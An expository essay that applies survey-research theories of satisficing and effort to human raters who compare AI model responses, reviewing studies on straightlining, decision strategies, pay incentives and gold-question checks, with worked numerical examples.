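The counts support the theory better for "don't know" answers, but these answers are ambiguous too. Krosnick and Alwin describe a case that the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981. Interviewers asked whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. When the questions did not offer a "no opinion" option, trust in the Russian leaders was strongly related to trust in the Arab nations. The relationship disappeared when interviewers first asked whether respondents had an opinion and the researchers excluded those who said no.

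People with no opinion may have been giving the same thoughtless answer to both questions. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Or people who did have opinions may have used the new option to avoid thinking about them. Krosnick and Alwin could not tell which version of the questions measured opinions more accurately, since either kind of answer might be satisficing.

In 2002, Krosnick and several co-authors reported nine experiments on no-opinion options. More people chose these options when a question came later in a survey, a finding that Holbrook and colleagues cite. This favours satisficing as an explanation, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions. The evidence would be weaker if the later questions were also about more obscure issues.

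### When careful people look careless

Identical answers can be sincere. In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) give the example of a teenager who has never been bullied and so should answer "never" to every question about bullying.

Reuning and Plutzer went further and argued that better questions can increase the number of identical answers. In their model, a careful respondent has a true position η on some scale, such as satisfaction with life. For each question, the respondent arrives at a mental answer

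X* = λη + ε

and then reports whichever of the available answers covers that value. Here λ measures how closely the question reflects the true position, and ε is a random error.

Suppose a very satisfied person has a λη of 2 and the top answer covers everything above 1. In Reuning and Plutzer's baseline simulation, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, which gives this person a 92% chance of choosing the top answer to any one question and a 67% chance of choosing it for all five questions on the scale. If better questions make the errors half as large, the chance of five identical answers rises to 99%, even though the person is just as careful as before.

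Researchers often delete people who give identical answers. In the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Survey, that would remove 1,198 people, or 16% of the sample, based on five questions about life satisfaction. Reuning and Plutzer found that deleting careful respondents can substantially bias a study's results. The same caution applies when a HelpSteer3 rater scores a response 4 out of 5 for correctness, clarity and everything else, because the rater may not have bothered to tell the qualities apart, or the response may be fairly good in every way.

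People also give worthless answers for different reasons. Leiner (2019) distinguishes meaningless answers, which come from people unwilling to give a valid one, from non-attitudes. The two can look identical on a single question, but only meaningless answers result from a lack of effort.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring effort more directly, but few have. Of the 141 articles that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, three used respondents' own reports of their effort and six used trap questions, which catch people who don't read the instructions. The rest mostly inferred satisficing from the answers. When a factor didn't have the predicted effect, researchers usually concluded that no satisficing had occurred in that survey, not that the theory was wrong. Under this reasoning, almost no result could count against the theory. Roberts and colleagues saw "little appetite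 for formal attempts to test or falsify the theory".

Later researchers have continued to apply the idea. Vriesema and Gehlbach, in *Assessing Survey Satisficing*, examined how common satisficing was in a survey of 409,721 school pupils and how it affected the data. Blazek and Siegel (2023) reviewed ways to prevent it, combining research on careless, random and inattentive answering. Hamby and Taylor, in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, came closer to testing the theory by randomly assigning students and paid website respondents to questionnaire formats that differed in difficulty.

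### Do the factors multiply?

If the factors multiply, as Krosnick suspected, the effect of one factor should depend on the level of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Of the 64 articles in the review that studied more than one factor, and so could have tested for interactions, 32 reported a significant one.

That total counts interactions whether or not they fit Krosnick's formula. In the other 32 articles, some researchers may have tested for an interaction, found none and left the result out, while others may never have tested for one.

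A null result would be weak evidence because interactions are hard to detect. To test whether difficulty matters more for bored people, a researcher has to estimate its effect separately among bored and keen people, using only part of the sample each time, and then compare two uncertain estimates. With equal groups, detecting an interaction as reliably as a main effect of the same size takes about four times as many people. Roberts and colleagues still regard the scarcity of reported interactions as a potential challenge to the theory.

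The Gallup experiments provide some of the best evidence that two of the factors, ability and difficulty, interact. Holbrook and colleagues estimated the effect of difficult wording separately for each level of education. A rise of 0.1 on their index increased the order effect by 2.8 points among people who had not finished high school and by 2.1 points among those with a high school education. Among people with some college, it added only 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Sixteen years after Krosnick published the theory, Holbrook and colleagues described this as the first evidence of such an interaction in order effects.

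Other results from the same experiments fit the formula less well. If ability and motivation multiply, fatigue should harm less educated respondents more. But the effect of the number of earlier questions did not differ significantly by education, and neither did the effect of full-sentence options. Difficult wording affected people aged 65 and over more than twice as strongly as younger people, but the older group showed no larger order effect overall.

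The review therefore gives fair support to the prediction that raters will satisfice more when comparisons are harder and when they are less able or less motivated, but it gives no estimate of how much more. There is much weaker support for the prediction that long responses harm bored raters' judgments far more than keen raters', because the Gallup result concerns difficulty and education, not motivation.

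There is also little evidence about the effects of payment and experience, which set raters apart from most respondents. Of the 141 articles, only four examined payments or other incentives, and only two examined the effect of having answered surveys before.

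## When is it worth a rater's while to read less?

Krosnick named three factors that lead people to satisfice, but he didn't explain how a person decides how much effort to make. Other researchers have modeled effort as a choice, where people think harder only as long as the benefit of extra thought outweighs the effort. Applied to raters, this idea can predict when someone will read two long responses in full, skim them or pick one without reading.

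### Counting the steps of a decision

To weigh effort against accuracy, we need to measure both. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured the effort of a decision strategy by counting its elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option.

To see how the strategies differ, suppose a rater could score two responses out of 10 on three qualities.

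| Quality | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 7 | 6 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |

In weighted adding, the rater multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A gets 6.7 and B gets 6.9, so the rater picks B. A rater who ignored the weights and added the scores would get 22 for A and 21 for B, and pick A.

The lexicographic strategy is to compare the options on the most important quality and look further only if they tie. A rater who puts correctness first would pick a slightly more correct response without finding out that the other is much more complete.

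In elimination by aspects, the rater starts with the most important quality, drops any option below a cut-off, and moves to the next quality until one option is left. With a cut-off of 6, the rater keeps both responses after checking correctness, then drops A on completeness. A satisficer following Simon's rule takes the first acceptable option. With a cut-off of 6 on every quality, the satisficer rejects A and takes B, but with a cut-off of 5, the satisficer takes A without looking at B.

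Payne and colleagues had a computer apply ten strategies to 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had two, five or eight options, and two, five or eight attributes. The measure of accuracy was

accuracy = (value of the strategy's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of weighted adding's choice − value of a random choice)

where "value" means the weighted total. Weighted adding therefore scores 1 by definition, and random choice scores 0. The table shows the results for five strategies, first with no limit on effort and then with a limit of 50 operations.

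| Strategy | Average operations, no limit | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, unequal weights | With limit, similar weights | With limit, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Adding without weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87–88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
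| Satisficing | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The best shortcut depended on the problem. When one attribute mattered much more than the others, the lexicographic strategy achieved 90% of the possible improvement over chance with less than 40% of the effort. When the attributes mattered about equally, adding them up without weighting them did better. Someone who wants accurate choices with little effort therefore has to change strategy from problem to problem.

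Satisficing took almost as many operations as the lexicographic strategy and was less than half as accurate. The figures above come from problems where one option could be worse than another in every respect. When Payne and colleagues removed such options, the accuracy of satisficing fell below 0.1, while the lexicographic strategy did about as well as before.

But the program used a rigid version of Simon's rule, in which an option had to score at least 300 out of 1,000 on every attribute. With eight attributes, a random option passes only about 6% of the time. When no option passed, the program chose at random, whereas Simon's house seller would have lowered the aspiration level.

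Shortcuts save more effort on bigger problems. With two options and two attributes, weighted adding took 28 operations on average and the lexicographic strategy took 21. With eight of each, weighted adding averaged 400 and the lexicographic strategy about 173. A rater has only two responses to compare, but they may differ on many attributes.

The simulation is less useful for estimating a rater's effort, because it gave every operation the same weight. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1989), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, later modeled mental effort using the same kind of operations. For a rater, the effort of "reading a value" varies widely. Judging a response's tone takes seconds, but judging its correctness may take several minutes and a web search. A rater who compares two responses on correctness alone uses the lexicographic strategy but saves little time. Raters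 save much more time by relying on a surface cue, a feature such as length or formatting that they can judge without close reading.

### What people do when time is short

When limited to 50 operations, the program often ran out of time before weighted adding had evaluated every option, so it chose the best one found so far. Elimination by aspects lost much less accuracy, and almost none when the weights were unequal. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure it is better to learn something about every option than everything about a few. By the same reasoning, a rater with two minutes to compare two long responses should read the opening of both rather than all of one.

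They then tested whether people adapt in the ways that worked best in the simulation. Sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices among four gambles, with a chance to win up to $9.99. The probabilities and prizes were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and a box opened only while the student's cursor was on it, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long. Students in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds per choice, but students in the experiment had only 15 seconds for half of their choices.

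The time limit cut the number of boxes the students opened from 35 to 17 on average. They spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67, and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also seemed to shift toward comparing all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, though this change was not quite statistically significant. When ten other students had 25 seconds, they worked faster but did not change strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first speed up, then focus on the most important information, and change strategy only if that isn't enough.

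The students became more accurate under the time limit with practice. In the first half of the session, their accuracy was 0.63 without a time limit and 0.33 with one. In the second half, it was 0.61 without a limit and 0.63 with one. They improved even though the experimenters didn't play out any gamble until the end.

The students also changed how they compared options when doing so saved no effort. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they more often compared the options on a single outcome at a time. In the simulation, unequal probabilities had changed the strategies' accuracy but hardly affected the effort they required, so Payne and colleagues inferred that the students cared about accuracy and weren't just avoiding work. However, these were small groups of students choosing between rows of numbers, whereas a rater has to extract the relevant facts from prose.

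### Shirking

Payne and colleagues compared a fixed list of strategies. In VanBeselaere's model of survey answering, a respondent can choose any amount of effort e. More effort increases both the benefit of answering, B(e), and its cost, C(e), and the respondent chooses the effort that maximizes

U(e) = B(e) − C(e)

Respondents benefit from answering a survey through satisfactions such as expressing an opinion or being helpful. A reliable answer requires a minimum of effort, and VanBeselaere calls choosing to give less "shirking", a term she borrowed from labour economics. She avoided the word "satisficing" because her respondents choose the best option available to them. They shirk because the benefits of an accurate survey go mostly to other people.

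The model includes all three of Krosnick's factors. Motivation raises the benefit of effort. Difficulty raises the effort that a reliable answer requires. Ability reduces the effort required and also makes effort less burdensome.

For example, suppose the benefit of effort e is 4√e and the cost is e. The respondent's best choice is an effort of 4, which counts as shirking if a reliable answer takes an effort of 6. Multiplying the benefit by 1.25, or cutting the cost by a fifth, raises the best effort to 6.25 and ends the shirking. The shirking also ends if the question gets easier and takes an effort of only 3, although the respondent works as hard as before. By this definition, a rater can begin to shirk just because the responses get longer.

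VanBeselaere could not observe the effort people made or the effort they needed to make. She assumed that each depends on measurable traits of the person and the question, plus random influences. With suitable assumptions about the randomness, the probability of shirking follows a logistic curve, so it can't exceed 100%, whereas the result of Krosnick's formula can.

Her assumptions don't guarantee that harder questions produce more shirking. A hard question may also make a respondent try harder, so shirking increases only if the effort required rises more than the effort made. She described her benefit and cost functions as only a sketch. She acknowledged that if benefits can include anything a person might enjoy, almost any behaviour counts as rational. To avoid this, she allowed only factors related to ability, motivation and difficulty.

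In one test, she looked for people who had answered three factual questions about politics unusually quickly and got at least one wrong. Only 32 people, about 1.5% of the sample, fit this description. After controlling for other traits, a college education cut the odds of being one of them by about four-fifths, while interest in politics made no clear difference. But educated people are more likely to know the answers, so they would less often be both quick and wrong even if they made no more effort than anyone else. The test therefore gives less support to ability as an explanation than it appears to, and no clear support to motivation.

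### When information has a price

VanBeselaere did not specify how effort leads to better answers. In models of rational inattention, people use effort to get information. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matejka and McKay, 2015) models a person who doesn't know what each option is worth and can study the options before choosing, which takes effort. The person decides what to find out and how thoroughly. Learning everything would take too much effort, so the person remains partly uncertain and sometimes picks the worse option.

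An earlier version of *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (McKay and Matejka, 2011) reported that a rationally inattentive person's choices follow the logit formula if the options look equally good beforehand. This is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, with each score equal to a response's value to the rater divided by λ, the cost of information. If A is worth two points more than B, the rater picks it 88% of the time when λ is 1, 73% when λ is 2 and 62% when λ is 4. If the options don't look equally good beforehand, the choice also depends on prior beliefs, so a rater who expects longer responses to be better will lean toward them before reading.

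The logit formula depends on a measure of the effort of acquiring information that is based on Shannon entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that other measures of this effort lead to other standard models of choice. A good fit between raters' choices and the Bradley–Terry formula is therefore little evidence about how they allocate their attention.

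### Do people keep to one rule?

Payne and colleagues observed students as they gathered information. Sandorf and Campbell (2019), in *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*, had to infer strategies from the final choices of 343 people in the Republic of Ireland. Each made 12 hypothetical choices between two trays of chicken breasts, and could also buy neither. The trays differed in price, region of origin and standards of food testing, traceability and animal health.

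Sandorf and Campbell drew up 944 satisficing rules, such as "take the first Irish tray that costs no more than €4". They assumed people looked at the left-hand tray first and took it if it was acceptable. They checked which respondents' choices fit at least one rule.

| Choices checked | Respondents who fit a rule |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 14% |
| First six | 26% |
| Last six | 34% |
| First four | 55% |
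| Middle four | 58% |
| Last four | 52% |

Random clicking can't explain the 14% of respondents who fit a rule over twelve choices. Twelve choices among three options can produce 531,441 sequences, and 944 rules can match at most 944 of them, so someone clicking at random would fit a rule less than 0.2% of the time. Four choices can produce only 81 sequences, so with 944 rules available, it is not surprising that about half of the respondents fit one over four choices.

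The rise from 26% to 34% is more informative because both figures cover six choices. Sandorf and Campbell suggest that fatigue may have led more people to satisfice later. The blocks of four show no such increase, so this evidence is weak.

Choices that fit a rule can also have another cause. The most common rule, which fit every choice made by about 8% of respondents, was to take the first Irish tray. Someone who cares far more about origin than anything else might make the same choices after weighing every attribute. Conversely, the 86% who fit no single rule may have switched rules or used shortcuts that weren't on the list. Sandorf and Campbell nevertheless interpreted the results as support for the usual assumption that most people weigh up the options.

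Using a standard model, Sandorf and Campbell estimated that respondents would pay an extra €2.50 for a tray of Irish chicken. When they allowed for people who kept to one satisficing rule, their estimate for the rest fell to €1.96.

Sandorf and Campbell also describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which people choose a strategy based on how much effort deliberation takes. People optimize when it takes little or no effort, satisfice when it takes somewhat more, and choose without deliberating when it takes too much. If this is right, someone may appear to switch strategies while following a single rule that weighs effort against benefit.

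### An illustration: how long to read

The following example applies such a rule to raters, using invented numbers. Suppose a rater who reads for t minutes picks the better response with probability

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.4(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Without reading, the rater is right half the time. Accuracy rises with reading time toward a limit of 90%, which it never quite reaches. The limit is below 100% because some pairs are too hard to judge. Each extra minute helps less than the one before, and τ (tau) determines how slowly accuracy improves. Here τ is set to the time it takes to read both responses once at 240 words a minute, so it grows with their length.

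Suppose also that a correct choice is worth 30 minutes of effort to the rater. The rater then wants to maximize 30 × accuracy − t. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it adds more than one-thirtieth to the probability of being right. Reading should stop when

(12/τ) × e^(−t/τ) = 1, or t = τ ln(12/τ)

If τ is 12 or more, even the first minute isn't worth the effort, and the best reading time is zero.

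| Words per response | τ (minutes) | Best reading time (minutes) | Reading time as a share of τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2 | 3.6 | 179% | 0.83 |
| 530 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 720 | 6 | 4.2 | 69% | 0.70 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 1.8 | 18% | 0.57 |
| 1,440 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

The rater has time to read short responses nearly twice. As responses get longer, reading time first rises because there is more to find out, then peaks at the length where the rater can read everything exactly once. Beyond that length, the rater starts to skim, which is weak satisficing. When responses are longer still, the rater chooses without reading, which is strong satisficing. The rater's motivation and way of deciding are the same throughout, so finding both kinds of satisficing doesn't show that some raters are lazier than others.

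Accuracy falls steadily as responses get longer, even while the rater spends more time on them, so reading time is a poor guide to accuracy here. A rater who spends 3.6 minutes on a pair could be 83% accurate on 240-word responses or 65% accurate on responses of nearly 900 words.

Close to the limit, the rater has little reason to read at all. With 1,200-word responses, reading for the best length of time beats guessing by the equivalent of only 11 seconds of effort, an advantage that a little boredom could cancel.

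The change is abrupt if comparing responses also takes a small, fixed amount of time. Suppose the rater must spend a minute on the prompt before the responses make any sense. Reading is then worthwhile only for responses of up to about 890 words. At that length, the rater spends about four and a half minutes on the pair, including the prompt, but if the responses are slightly longer, the rater reads nothing.

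Real raters who don't read will probably use a surface cue, such as length, instead of guessing at random. If the longer response is better 60% of the time, a rater who goes by length starts at 60% accuracy, and the ceiling is still 90%. For a pair with a τ of 6, the rater's best reading time drops from 4.2 minutes to 2.4, and accuracy stays at 70%. The cue saves the rater time but doesn't improve the employer's data. It makes the choices more accurate only when the responses are so long that the rater would hardly have read them anyway.

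The example also gives a possible reason for the ratio in Krosnick's formula. If a correct choice is worth V minutes of effort to the rater, the best reading time leaves accuracy τ/V below its ceiling. τ is higher for harder texts and lower for more able raters, and V measures motivation. The loss of accuracy is then proportional to difficulty divided by the product of ability and motivation, until the rater stops reading. This result applies to the loss of accuracy rather than the probability of satisficing, and it depends on the curve being exponential.

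Whether a rater stops reading entirely also depends on the form of the model. In the plain logit version of rational inattention, a rater always picks the better response more than half the time, however much effort information takes. Improving accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about a hundred times as much effort as improving it from 50% to 51%, so it is always worth finding out something. In the reading example, even a small first gain in accuracy takes a lot of effort if the text is long, which seems more realistic when a rater has to understand a whole argument before judging it.

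### What the rater would have to know

To find the best reading time, the rater must know the shape of the accuracy curve, the value of τ for this pair and the value of a correct choice before starting to read. But a rater usually learns how hard a pair is by reading it. The calculation also takes effort, which the model leaves out.

Simon would have objected to the whole approach because he doubted that people could do the calculations economists assumed, and including the effort of thinking makes those calculations harder. In a talk summarized by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he argued that a person who is rational in his sense doesn't maximize anything.

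An economist could reply that people don't need to do the arithmetic if experience leads them to roughly the right amount of effort. The students in the gambling experiment improved with practice, presumably without counting elementary operations.

Simple rules can come close to the optimum. The next table compares the best reading time with two simple rules. One is Simon's kind of rule, with an aspiration level of 70% accuracy, and the other is to spend four minutes on every pair. Each entry gives minutes of reading, with accuracy in brackets.

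| τ (minutes) | Best time | Read until 70% accurate | Always four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 (83%) | 1.4 (70%) | 4 (85%) |
| 6 | 4.2 (70%) | 4.2 (70%) | 4 (69%) |
| 12 | 0 (50%) | 8.3 (70%) | 4 (61%) |

In these three cases, a rater with the four-minute habit loses at most the equivalent of 36 seconds of effort per pair compared with the best reading time. The rater doesn't need to know τ, and on the longest pair the employer gets much better data. But a rater needs some basis for choosing a habit. Four minutes works well here because a correct choice is worth 30 minutes. If it were worth only five, the rater would do best not to read any of these pairs, and the habit would waste effort every time. A rater who rarely learns whether a choice was correct has little chance to discover which habit is worthwhile.

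An employer could check which rule raters follow by recording how their reading time changes with response length. Reading time should rise and then fall if raters weigh effort against benefit as in the example, keep rising if they read until they are sure enough, and stay level if they work by habit. A study that used only short responses could easily miss the fall. The length at which reading time starts to fall depends on how much a correct choice is worth to the rater, and so partly on pay and on the risk that someone will notice a wrong one.

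## Do pay and checking make raters more careful than survey respondents?

Paid raters have a reason to be careful that most survey respondents lack, because they may lose the fee or the job if they are careless. But pay can also give them a reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on what the employer pays for and whether anyone can tell a careful choice from a careless one.

### What a rater stands to lose

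According to Krosnick, survey respondents make an effort because they enjoy thinking, care about the topic or believe the survey will do some good. Raters can have the same motives. A chemist may enjoy finding the mistake in a response about enzymes, and many people take pride in doing a job properly. But raters rarely choose the topics, and it is hard to stay interested over dozens of pairs of responses. Money is a steadier motive. If the employer rejects their work, raters can lose both the fee for the current task and the chance of further work.

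Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured how the fear of not being paid affects work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. An employer there can refuse to pay for poor work, and a refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating, which serves as a reputation. Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling errors. They told a random half of the workers that finding a single error would guarantee the payment. Among workers with no prospect of a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors on average than those without it. Workers without the guarantee apparently treated even a flat fee as depending on quality, because they didn't know how many errors they had to find to be paid.

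Proofreading is like a rater's work in that errors can be anywhere in the text, so finding them all requires reading all of it. Misspellings are easier to recognize than false claims, though, because most readers can see that a misspelled word is wrong, while a false claim may look just like a true one.

Workers with good reputations tend to do better work. *Crowd IQ* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012) found that groups of Mechanical Turk workers with high reputations outperformed groups with low ones on a standard IQ questionnaire. That doesn't show that people work harder to protect their reputations, since able workers would earn better ones anyway.

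Pride is harder to measure, and small payments may weaken it. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. Compared with no bonus, a large enough bonus for correct answers raised scores, but a very small one lowered them. The small payment may have displaced the satisfaction of doing well, though psychologists disagree about this explanation.

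### Piece rates reward speed

If an employer pays $1.50 per comparison, a rater who spends ten minutes on each pair earns $9 an hour, and one who spends three minutes earns $30. In the benefit-minus-cost model of effort, the cost of each minute of reading then includes lost earnings as well as effort.

A bonus for each correct choice can still reward speed over care if there is always more work to do. Suppose a rater who spends ten minutes on each comparison is right 85% of the time, and one who spends three minutes is right 70% of the time. In an hour, the careful rater completes six comparisons and gets about five right, while the quick one completes 20 and gets 14 right. The quick rater would collect almost three times as much in bonuses. To reward care, the employer has to base the bonus on the share of correct choices instead of the number.

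Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but reading closely is still tiring, and a rater can let their attention drift during paid time. If the employer also sets a target number of comparisons per hour, raters again have a reason to hurry.

The raters for *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of comparisons in seven languages, were closely supervised. Fifteen raters at the data company Toloka earned an average of $25 an hour. Each first completed five training examples, and the project lead checked that they understood the task. For every pair, they chose the better response on five criteria, including truthfulness and safety, and wrote a reason for each choice. The lead reviewed the work in English, French and Spanish, and the raters reviewed each other's work in the other languages.

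These raters took an average of 12 minutes per pair, which cost about $5 in wages. The English responses averaged about 240 words, so reading a pair once would take two minutes. The raters also had to check facts where necessary and write about 150 words of reasons. The 12-minute average suggests that they didn't rush, but we can't tell from it how much of the time they spent reading.

### What more money buys

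In an experiment published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. But paying by quota, where workers had to finish a set amount of work to get paid, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho and colleagues got a different result in the proofreading experiment. Workers who learned after accepting the job that they would get an extra $1 regardless of performance found 1.3 more errors than those who got only the basic $0.50. So did workers who would get the $1 only if they found 75% of the errors that others found. The conditional bonus cost less because about half of the workers missed it, so total pay averaged $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

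These gains are modest and barely statistically significant. Tripling the pay led workers to find 1.3 more of the 20 errors (6.5%). In a follow-up that varied the bonus, five cents made little or no difference, and workers found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar.

Ho and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit from higher pay because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear how much work was enough. When workers are unsure how much work is enough, higher pay gives them more to lose by doing too little.

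Workers may also judge a payment against what they are used to. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin and colleagues found that the size of a quality bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. An employer who cuts raters' pay halfway through a project might therefore get worse work than one who pays the lower rate from the start. In the IQ experiment, Kosinski and colleagues also found that higher pay did not always improve performance.

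The effect of a bonus also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues found that a quality bonus helped workers decide whether pairs of images were identical. It made little difference to transcribing handwriting, where workers already got 95% of the words right. It also did not help with short recordings of people with heavy accents, though accuracy there was only 75%.

Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that a bonus helps only when extra effort improves the work. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with finding 0.42 more errors, whereas workers who spent longer on the recordings were no more accurate. These are only correlations, and conscientious people may both take longer and do better for other reasons.

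A bonus may improve some preference comparisons more than others. If one response contradicts itself in the fourth paragraph, a bonus may persuade a rater to read that far. But if the choice depends on whether a chemical treatment for damp walls works, and the rater can't find out, a bonus is less likely to improve the judgment.

### How well do gold questions catch skimmers?

An employer has to measure the quality of raters' choices before rewarding or dismissing raters for it. One method is to mix in gold questions, which are comparisons with a known answer. Suppose careful raters get 15% of these wrong and skimmers get 30% wrong. On 20 gold questions, careful raters will average three errors and skimmers six, but by chance some skimmers will make fewer errors than some careful raters.

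| Errors that count as failing | Skimmers caught | Careful raters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 76% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 58% | 7% |
| 7 or more | 39% | 2% |

The mistakes add up if the employer keeps testing. With a cutoff of six errors and a new set of 20 questions each month, 57% of careful raters would fail at least once in a year. A longer test is much more accurate. With 100 gold questions and a cutoff of 22 errors, the employer would catch 97% of skimmers and wrongly flag 4% of careful raters. But the employer pays for every gold question and learns nothing new from it about the responses.

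Catching 58% of skimmers may still be enough to deter them, depending on what they would lose. Suppose one comparison in ten is a gold question, so a rater meets 20 of them in 200 comparisons. At $1.50 per comparison, the rater earns $300 regardless of speed. A rater who takes three minutes per pair finishes in 10 hours, while one who takes ten minutes needs 33. If the skimmer can earn $15 an hour elsewhere, the 23 hours saved are worth $350. But skimming raises the chance of failing the test by about 52 percentage points, so on money alone, careful reading is worthwhile only if failing would cost the rater more than about $680. Losing a steady job might cost that much, but losing access to one of several similar websites might not. Hourly raters don't gain paid time elsewhere by skimming, so a smaller threat should work on them.

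Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold question must have an answer that is certain and must look like the other comparisons. They tested this with 90 people from Prolific, who each picked the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. Half of the raters saw gold questions that looked like the other pairs, and the other half saw gold questions whose prompts included an instruction to select a particular response.

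Raters who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between passing and failing raters was thus 11 points with the disguised questions and seven with the explicit instructions, or about 0.8 and 0.5 correct choices out of seven. In an experiment this small, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

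Liu and colleagues offered everyone the bonus, so their results can't show whether it made anyone more careful. The results do suggest that gold questions help identify the raters who are already more accurate.

Another difficulty is that each check needs a certain right answer. If everyone agrees which response is better, even a skimmer may see the difference. The employer most needs to know who reads to the end, but the pairs that test this may be ones on which even experts disagree. The employer could instead copy a sound response and plant a serious factual error near the end of the copy, much as Ho and colleagues planted misspellings. The right choice would be certain, but a rater who read only the opening paragraphs would have to guess.

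An employer could instead check a rater by having an expert judge some of the same pairs. This works badly when careful people disagree. Suppose careful judges split 75 to 25 on every pair. A careful rater will then agree with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will agree 60%. To tell these two raters apart with a 10% risk of error either way, the expert would have to judge roughly 2,500 pairs.

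*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a related paper by most of the same researchers, reports such calculations for four real datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 comparisons checked by experts for each rater. An employer who could pay for that much expert time might as well have the experts do the rating.

One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice and check whether they make the same choice. Differences in taste between people don't affect this check, because it compares each rater only with themselves. If a careful rater repeats a choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 65 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart.

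However, the calculation assumes that a rater who isn't reading carefully picks at random. Satisficing theory suggests that many will use a surface cue instead. A rater who always picks the longer response will make the same choice every time and pass the test.

### Paying raters to agree

An employer who doesn't know the correct answers can also compare raters with each other and pay a bonus when two of them make the same choice. If the raters can't communicate, reading carefully seems to be the best way to match another careful rater, but raters can also match by using the same shortcut.

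Suppose careful raters pick the better response 85% of the time, the longer response is better 60% of the time, and careful raters' errors are unrelated to length or to each other. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the same response as a colleague.

| | Colleague reads carefully | Colleague picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reads carefully | 74.5% | 57% |
| Rater picks the longer response | 57% | 100% |

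If everyone else reads carefully, doing the same raises a rater's chance of a match by 17.5 percentage points. With a $1 bonus, that is worth 17.5 cents for several extra minutes of work. If everyone else judges by length, careful reading lowers the expected bonus by 43 cents. Raters therefore do best by copying the others, as long as the bonus is large enough to pay for careful reading, but they earn more for less effort when everyone judges by length. Raters who find out after each pair whether they matched could learn this shortcut without discussing it. The employer would see almost perfect agreement and might take it for a sign of good data.

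Paying raters to agree with each other can still be useful where they have no obvious shortcut to agreement. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues that compared fourteen incentive schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Of these four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference. The bonus was just three cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Such payments are riskier with long model responses, because raters can see at once which response is longer or has more headings and could use that as a shortcut.

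### Practice and boredom

Raters repeat the same kind of task, which becomes easier as they get used to the guidelines and learn where errors tend to be. But they also get bored. In Krosnick's formula, if practice reduces difficulty by a fifth and boredom reduces motivation by a fifth, the probability of satisficing stays the same. Practice and boredom could therefore both be affecting raters even if their error rate is steady.

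Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) ran the closest survey experiment in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*. They paid members of a German online panel between €0.60 and €2.50 for each of six surveys, plus €2 for completing all six, regardless of the quality of their answers. One group got the same six questions every month, each in a randomly chosen version. For two questions, the versions differed in the order of the answers. For another two, respondents either agreed or disagreed with a statement or chose between explicit alternatives. The last two questions either did or didn't offer "don't know".

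Kraemer and colleagues take it as a sign of satisficing when different versions of a question get different answers. In the first survey, 78% of respondents said that the state should be responsible for providing housing when that answer came first, and 50% when it came last. The table gives this difference and those for the other questions, in percentage points.

| Question | What varied | First survey | Sixth survey |
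|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Order of answers | 28.0 | 14.1 |
| Trust in other people | Order of answers | 7.7 | 4.1 |
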